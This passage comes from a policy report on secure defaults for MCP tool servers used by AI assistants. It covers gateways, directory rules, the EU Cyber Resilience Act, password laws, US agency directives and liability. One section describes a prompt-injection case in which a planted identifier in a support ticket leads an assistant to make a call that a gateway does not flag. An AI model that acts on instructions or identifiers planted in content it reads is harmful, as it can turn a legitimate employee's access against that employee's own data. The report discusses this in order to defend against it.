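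Isolation doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it is a better default than prompts for actions a machine can confine. But it can't prevent a server from deleting a draft the employee needed instead of one she wanted to delete, if both are in a folder the server may change. Hosts would do best to combine isolation with prompts, and save the prompts for the few actions that are hard to undo. For much the same reason, Chrome's makers waited to warn users about unencrypted sites until those warnings would be rare.

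### Gateways that companies run themselves

A company can set stricter defaults for its own employees now by putting a gateway in front of its servers, without waiting for Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft to tighten their rules. The gateway acts as an MCP server to the assistant and as a client to the company's servers, so neither needs new software. The company can then require a login, limit permissions and log every call without changing the protocol.

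A gateway can also control which servers employees can reach. An open-source gateway published by jrmatherly adds servers that fail a security scan to the company's list but keeps them disabled until an administrator has reviewed them. Nine of the registries in OX's test had no such step.

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so a gateway can no longer check a caller once and trust the rest of the conversation. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that gateways must now inspect every call.

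Kale also points out that a check on the network can miss some attacks. Servers now keep track of unfinished work by giving the client an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket. If an attacker plants a different identifier in a support ticket that the assistant reads, the assistant may use it in a call that otherwise looks normal at the gateway, because it comes from a genuine employee using a tool she is allowed to use. To catch the attack, the server has to check that the identifier belongs to her. Malicious code in an interactive interface is also hard to stop at the gateway, because it runs inside the host.

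Calls to a server on the employee's own laptop also don't pass through a network gateway, because they never leave the machine. For these, the company needs controls on the laptop, such as those in Windows. Microsoft lets administrators decide which servers each agent may use and manage this through Intune, its tool for administering company devices. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues for this kind of layered protection, with controls on how tools run and what they may contact in addition to those at the gateway.

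### Small developers and servers out of reach

Directory rules are easier for large vendors to meet. To submit a remote server to Claude's directory, a developer needs a Team or Enterprise account, according to Manufact's guide to the process. Anthropic also requires that the server connect only to services the developer owns or may legitimately pass requests to. A storage company can easily show this for its own service, but a volunteer who has written a better server for that service may not be able to. If a server has a different address for each customer, OpenAI accepts it only from "trusted developers" with whom it has an established relationship.

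The companies also have broad discretion. OpenAI may remove a server for any reason without notice, although the developer can appeal. Anthropic bars servers that transfer money or generate images with AI. The ban on money transfers has an obvious safety purpose, but the ban on image generation is harder to explain that way. Both companies make AI models and decide which outside services reach their users, so a developer who competes with them has reason to worry about how they use that power. Anthropic's automatic "Community" listing helps small developers because they don't have to wait for human review, but servers listed this way also get less scrutiny.

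Developers who can't get listed can still offer their servers to users directly. Anthropic's *Browsing and connecting to tools from the directory* explains that Claude users can add an unverified server by entering its address. ChatGPT makes users acknowledge a risk warning for each such server, and on Business plans only administrators and owners can add one. Without this option, Anthropic and OpenAI could shut out any developer they disliked, but it also lets an attacker avoid their review by persuading someone to paste an address.

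Other hosts set fewer conditions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has a full-permission mode that can skip approval for commands on the user's machine. As with OpenClaw, only Auxilia's own developers and users can change its permissive defaults.

Many servers never go through a directory. Kale cites a scan by Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, which found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. Even if all 950 servers in Claude's directory were among them, they would make up less than 8%. The comparison doesn't measure use, since a popular listed server may have more users than thousands of unlisted ones. Some of the services Censys found must require a login.

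Anthropic and OpenAI could still reduce the number of exposed servers by giving companies less reason to put them online. Both now offer tunnels that connect their assistants to servers inside private networks, though Anthropic's was still a research preview in July. The owner of the customer-records server that Zhou and colleagues found could have used a tunnel to connect it to an assistant without giving it a public address. Strangers then could not have reached the server, even if it required no login.

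## How can governments require secure defaults?

A government can make a secure default a condition of selling software, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can set conditions only for servers whose makers want a listing. The European Union has done this in its Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), most of which applies from December 2027. Governments can also order their own agencies to turn on a safeguard, refuse to buy products without it, publish advice, or let injured people sue.

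### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Companies may supply these products in the EU only if the products meet a list of essential security requirements. One requirement is that they come "with a secure by default configuration". According to the wording on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, a manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. This exception would let a consultancy that builds a file server for one company agree with that company to leave the login off, but it would not cover a standard file server sold to thousands of customers.

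The same list requires products to guard against unauthorised access, for instance by authentication, and to record relevant activity unless the user opts out. That covers the caller's identity and logging, two of the five defaults that matter when an assistant asks to delete a file. The list doesn't mention a person's approval of an agent's action or a host's trust in a tool's labels, because it was written for digital products in general.

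The duty stops short of making any safeguard mandatory to use, so the customer can still turn the login off.

The duty also depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. According to the text in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), the requirements apply on the basis of that assessment "and where applicable". The maker of a bus-timetable server could reasonably conclude that it needs no login, while the maker of a server with a `delete_file` tool would find that hard to justify. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published in July, says manufacturers must measure risk against the legal standard of appropriate security, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. In the adoption model's terms, the CRA requires manufacturers to count harm to their users that they would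 otherwise ignore. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the regulation is, and breaking the essential requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties start on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

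One duty is already in force and also covers older products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the vulnerability and a full notification within 72 hours. This could affect disputes like the one over stdio, where Anthropic told OX Security that the behaviour was part of the design. The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a threat can exploit, with no exception for behaviour the maker intended. If attackers used a permissive default to break into a commercial product, its manufacturer might have to report the default as a vulnerability even if it still believed the default was the right choice.

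Businesses hoped that the EU would soften the CRA in 2026. In February the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) complained that a planned simplification of EU digital law left the CRA's burdens "untouched". The CRA's main dates have not moved. On 2 August, a provision aligning the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the CRA began to apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

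### Which agent software counts as a product?

Under the Commission's guidance, whether software counts as a product depends largely on where it runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of an app installed on a phone, which is a product. A web application that the user opens only in a browser is not a product unless it supports a product's functions. The table applies these general rules to agent software, which the guidance doesn't address separately.

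| Software | Does the secure-default duty apply? |
|---|---|
| The text of the MCP or A2A specification | No, because a text is not software |
| A file server sold for customers to install | Yes |
| The same file server, run by its seller as an online service | Usually not |
| A commercial assistant for a desktop or phone | Yes, along with any remote service of the maker's that it needs |
| An assistant that people use only in a browser | Usually not |
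| A file server that a company writes for its own staff | No, because nobody supplies it to the market |
| A free, open-source SDK | No, though an organisation behind it may have lighter duties |
| A free server by a volunteer | No |

The largest gap is remote servers. The CRA covers a remote service only as part of a product, and only if the product's manufacturer designed the service, or had it designed, and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. If a storage company sells a desktop app that depends on the company's own MCP server, the rules cover both, but they don't cover a third party's server merely because an employee's assistant can connect to it. A separate EU directive requires larger cloud companies to manage security risks, but it governs how they run their organisations, not a product's default settings.

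The CRA would therefore not directly cover many of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues found. It might have helped the owner of the exposed customer-records system if the owner had bought a packaged server, because the package would have had to block strangers until someone changed the setting. The CRA would have made no difference if the company's engineers wrote the server themselves.

SDKs matter because many developers inherit their defaults. According to Orrick, free open-source software isn't legally "on the market" unless its publisher makes money from it, for example by charging for it or using it to sell other services. An organisation that gives such software sustained support can still be an "open-source software steward" if the software is intended for commercial use. The Linux Foundation company that houses MCP seems a likely steward, but that depends on how much it supports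 the SDKs.

A steward must write and follow a policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It does not have to supply a secure default configuration, and authorities can't fine it. MCP's maintainers could therefore leave every SDK default unchanged without breaking the CRA.

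Pressure on SDKs would come from the companies that build on them. A manufacturer must check the components it uses, including free ones, and handle vulnerabilities in all of them. Yang and colleagues found that the Python SDK's client failed to check which authorization server had issued a token. A company selling an assistant built on that client would have to fix the fault in its own product and report it to the SDK's maintainers, unless they already knew. If the company wrote a fix, it would normally have to share it.

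The company also couldn't defend itself by blaming the SDK. Addleshaw Goddard notes that whoever assembles components into a new product and sells it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. For commercial products, this is close to LangChain's position in the stdio dispute that application authors are responsible for untrusted input.

MCP makes authorization optional, so governments can require it and servers that demand a token will still conform to the protocol. A manufacturer might argue that MCP leaves it no choice, since a server with a login would turn away clients that can't obtain a token, but the protocol offers little support for this argument. Orrick reports that the guidance allows for conflicts with mandatory interoperability requirements, but the manufacturer must document the conflict and reduce the risk in some other way.

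### Standards that arrive six weeks before the deadline

"Secure by default" is a general requirement, and European standards bodies are supposed to specify which settings meet it. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's *Official Journal*, the authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use other methods, but it then has to demonstrate compliance itself.

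These standards are late. In July 2026, cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* called them the most important missing piece of the CRA's machinery. That month, the Commission proposed extending the deadlines for the standards due in 2026 by two months. On 10 November it settled on a three-month extension, according to IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*.

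The EN 40000 series of standards applies to all kinds of products and covers authentication, access control, logging and secure default configurations. Its fourth part, which will set out technical controls, matters most for defaults but comes last. The standards on technical measures are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers must comply. The standards body ETSI has also drafted 17 standards for particular product groups. The groups that IBF Solutions names include browsers, password managers and operating systems, but not agent software, so a company that sells an MCP server will probably have to work from the general standards.

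Standards writers can also reopen a gap that legislators meant to close. The EN 18031 standards support the EU's security rules for radio equipment, such as wireless cameras. Two clauses let a manufacturer allow users to set no password. According to *Guia aplicacion EN 18031*, from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, the EU restricted the standards because a device without a password would not properly address the risk. A manufacturer that uses the option loses the presumption that its product complies. The EU could restrict a future standard in the same way if it treated an optional login as a secure default.

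### A ban on "admin" as a password

Laws on default passwords are older and much narrower than the CRA. They respond to attacks by malware such as Mirai, which took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices in 2016. Mirai got in by trying about 60 common username and password combinations that manufacturers had set and most owners had never changed.

| | California | United Kingdom |
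|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2020 | April 2024 |
| Products | Connected devices | Connectable consumer devices, with some exceptions |
| Password rule | Unique to each device, or the user must set new credentials before first use | Unique to each device, or set by the user |
| Further duties | Reasonable security features | A contact for reporting flaws, and a stated period of security updates |
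| Enforcement | The state attorney general and local government lawyers | A national regulator, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |

California's rule is the looser of the two. It requires "reasonable" security, and for devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, either password method counts as reasonable. The UK's password rule is itself a requirement, and it also excludes passwords that are unique but easy to guess, such as ones that count upwards from one device to the next.

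Neither law depends on the owner making a good choice. A camera maker must either give each camera its own password at the factory or have the software make the owner set one, so printing advice in the manual isn't enough. An inspector can check this by buying two cameras and comparing them.

The effect of the laws is much harder to determine. Manufacturers often sell one model in many countries, so comparing places with and without a law doesn't isolate its effect. Devices sold before the laws can stay online for years, and some makers had already begun to drop shared passwords after Mirai. The laws also don't address other weaknesses, such as software faults.

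Both laws cover devices, so they would not apply to an MCP server that a developer downloads and runs. A similar rule for such servers would be easy to write: the software must not answer any caller until the operator has either created credentials or declared the server public. That rule would suit both the company's file server and the bus timetables.

### Orders to agencies, one followed and one ignored

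A government doesn't need a product law to change its own systems. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which ordered civilian federal agencies to secure their email and websites. A 2014 statute gives the department power to issue such orders. The directive set a series of deadlines:

- Within 90 days, agencies had to offer encryption on their mail servers and publish a DMARC policy of at least "none".
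- Within 120 days, their public websites had to use HTTPS and tell browsers to refuse unencrypted connections.
- Within a year, their DMARC policy had to be "reject".

About three-quarters of agency domains met the final deadline, and overall use of DMARC later passed 91%. The department let agencies start with a DMARC policy of "none", as Google and Yahoo do for bulk senders, but it also set a deadline for moving to a stricter policy.

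An order alone wasn't enough. In 2015, the White House told agencies to move their websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016, and many missed that deadline. The 2017 directive came with closer supervision. Agencies had to submit plans and report progress, and the department could check most of the work from outside by looking up a public record or opening a web page.

A much larger federal mandate had failed two decades earlier. In the 1980s many governments expected a family of network protocols called OSI (Open Systems Interconnection) to replace TCP/IP, the protocols the internet runs on. The US government published the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP) in 1988, and from August 1990 agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new networking products. Agencies bought some OSI products but mostly kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

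| | GOSIP | Directive 18-01 |
|---|---|---|
| What agencies had to do | Ask for OSI when buying new products | Switch safeguards on |
| State of the technology | Late, expensive and little used | In wide use |
| Value to one agency acting alone | Low, since few others could be reached through OSI | High, since its own name became harder to forge |
| How to check | Read purchasing documents | Scan from outside |
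| Ways out | Waivers, or leaving OSI unused | Few |

The comparison with GOSIP isn't exact, because GOSIP was about compatibility rather than security, but its designers made the mistake that Schiller's distinction helps avoid. They made OSI mandatory to buy, which is close to mandatory to implement, and left agencies free not to use it. A vendor could satisfy a contract by including OSI software that nobody ever ran. TCP/IP came free with many computers and connected its users to a growing number of universities and companies. In the adoption model's terms, almost all of the network benefit *n* came from TCP/IP, which the government was trying to replace. Directive 18-01, by contrast, called for agencies to improve the network they were already on.

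If the US government told agencies to buy only MCP servers that support OAuth, it would repeat GOSIP's mistake, because agencies could leave the login off. An order that agencies' internet-facing servers refuse calls without a token, unless they offer only public information, would be much closer to Directive 18-01. The technology exists, each agency would be safer immediately, and Zhou and colleagues have shown that outsiders can find open servers by scanning. Checking the exceptions would take more work, because someone would have to confirm that each exempt server offers only public information.

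European governments can require secure defaults in the products they buy. Under the CRA, a member state can't impose extra cybersecurity conditions on the sale of compliant products for matters the regulation covers. France could not, for example, ban a compliant file server from its shops because it lacked some extra check. But a French ministry could require that check in its own contracts, if the requirement was necessary and proportionate. The European Union also requires public buyers to take CRA compliance into account. A supplier that builds a stricter version for the ministry may find it simpler to sell the same version to everyone.

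### Advice that binds nobody

US government work aimed specifically at agents is so far all voluntary. The most detailed document on MCP is the NSA's paper of May 2026. The NSA compares MCP to early web protocols and calls its design "flexible and underspecified". It concludes that MCP's security depends on how carefully people implement it rather than on guarantees in the protocol. Its main recommendations are for organisations that use MCP:

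- Choose servers that someone still maintains, and review their code under the strictest process available.
- Keep tools that handle sensitive data apart from public ones, and run the server locally when the data is private.
- Send outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only approved destinations.
- Check every input to a tool, and treat every output as untrusted.
- Run each tool in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible.
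- Log each call with its exact inputs and the identities involved.
- Scan the network regularly for servers that have no login or that nobody authorised.

An organisation can do nearly all of this alone and benefit immediately, a condition that helped SSH spread. But the NSA also recommends that sensitive messages carry a cryptographic signature and an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter a message or resend it later. MCP has no such feature, so the programs at both ends would have to add it in the same way. A company could arrange that between its own assistants and servers, but not with servers run by others.

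The paper gives protocol designers much less advice. It lists "clearer protocol specifications" among the things secure defaults need, but doesn't recommend that MCP's maintainers make authorization mandatory. The NSA (2026) went a little further in its announcement, writing that the paper outlines gaps that "must be addressed" before people can use MCP securely and confidently, but it didn't say who must address them.

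The agency offers the paper "as is", mainly to defence contractors and those who run national security systems. The agency can issue binding directives for those systems, but this paper isn't one. A developer who ignores every recommendation breaks no rule, although a defence contractor's customer might ask about it.

For general advice on agents, the NSA refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from April 2026 that it credits to Australia's cyber security centre. The guidance advises organisations that adopt agents, but doesn't give any government the power to reject a protocol or product.

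NIST, the US standards institute that also issued GOSIP, is doing work more directly related to the protocols. In January 2026 its centre for AI standards asked the public for information on how to secure agents, and in February it started an initiative to support industry-led standards for agents, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Also in February, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. The proposal builds on existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, and the centre asked companies for comments and use cases.

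None of this obliges MCP's maintainers or any developer to change a default. It could matter later if NIST produces a tested configuration that an agency order or a purchasing contract can cite. Directive 18-01 worked partly because it relied on standards the IETF had already written. Somebody still has to define an adequate login for an agent that runs while its user is away.

### Who can sue over a permissive default?

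Liability applies only after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying damages can change a manufacturer's choices beforehand. In the adoption model, an ordinary server author who had to compensate her users would add the check even if nobody else did.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As the CRA summarises it, a manufacturer is liable "irrespective of fault" for damage caused by its product's lack of safety. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court will presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the CRA's main duties apply, a permissive default that breaches them could therefore make a claim considerably easier to win.

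The directive treats software as a product even when it runs as an online service, so it covers many remote servers that the CRA leaves out. But it protects only individuals, and it doesn't cover data they use for professional purposes. If a stranger uses an unprotected file server to delete a family's photographs and a company's contracts, the family may have a claim under the directive against the server's commercial maker, but the company would have to rely on its contract with the maker or on national law. A volunteer who publishes a server for free outside any business is exempt, though a manufacturer that builds the volunteer's code into its own product is liable for defects in that code.

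The United States has no equivalent statute for software. Customers can sue for negligence or breach of contract, but software licences usually disclaim most liability, and courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used that power against ASUS, a maker of home routers, over a bad default. ASUS sold a feature that let people reach a storage drive over the internet. According to the commission, ASUS did not explain that the default settings also gave everyone else on the internet access, and hackers got into more than 12,900 people's drives in 2014. ASUS settled in 2016 and agreed to independent security audits for 20 years.

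That case closely resembles one of an MCP file server that answers requests from anyone, but it also shows the limits of the approach. The commission acted two years after the break-in, against a single company, and the settlement set no rule for other manufacturers. The commission's argument also rested partly on ASUS having advertised its routers as secure. It would be harder to bring a case against a developer who publishes an MCP server with a plain warning that it has no login.

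### Old technology, volunteers and paperwork

Critics of security rules often warn that a law will lock in today's technology. MCP is a good example, since its maintainers deprecated Dynamic Client Registration sixteen months after recommending it. If a government had written that recommendation into law, companies might now be legally required to use a method that MCP is preparing to remove. Advice also goes out of date quickly. The NSA devoted part of its paper to protecting sessions, and ten weeks later MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol.

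The usual solution is to require a result and leave the method open. The European Union describes the CRA's requirements as "technology-neutral", and a requirement to be "secure by default" would still have applied after every revision of MCP so far. But manufacturers can't be sure what the phrase means for their product, and the standards that should define it will arrive barely in time. A narrow rule, such as the ban on shared passwords, is clear and won't go out of date, because it prohibits a practice that will never be safe and lets manufacturers choose any replacement.

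Requiring secure defaults could burden volunteers, a serious concern in a field that depends on free SDKs and servers. EU legislators listened to open-source developers about this. Under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), someone who publishes free software without making money from it has no duties, and neither does someone who only contributes code to another person's project. According to Orrick, a donation link doesn't change this, even if the donations exceed the project's costs.

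The CRA may still create work for maintainers, since hundreds of manufacturers could send the same volunteer questions about the same library. It lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software. Manufacturers or public bodies could pay for these, and one assessment could then answer many of the questions.

Because of the exemption, a volunteer who publishes a free server has no legal reason to require a login, even though a free server without one can do as much damage as a commercial one. As in the adoption model, a partial mandate leads the remaining authors to add the check only if it covers enough authors to begin with, and nobody yet knows whether the CRA will cover enough of those who write MCP servers. The fairest way to reach volunteers is probably to put the safeguard in the SDK, where using it takes them little effort, and to have the companies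 that profit from the SDK pay for the work.

Compliance on paper is the hardest of these problems. Agencies complied with GOSIP by buying software they didn't use, and thousands of domain owners met Google's requirement by publishing a DMARC record without requesting any action against mail that fails its checks. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a rule requiring software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real security. The CRA could have a similar problem, since most manufacturers will assess their own products and can decide that a requirement isn't "applicable".

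Regulators can reduce the risk by testing what a product does. To test the check on callers, an inspector could install a commercial MCP server, change no settings and send it a request without a token. If the server runs the tool, the manufacturer has to explain why that is appropriate. The CRA lets national authorities do this on a large scale through what the European Union calls "sweeps", which are coordinated inspections of a whole product category at once.

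It makes sense for regulators to start with the login, where a failure is easy to demonstrate and hard to dispute. Other defaults are harder to test. An inspector can see whether an assistant asks before it deletes a file, but not whether people still read the question after the thirtieth prompt.
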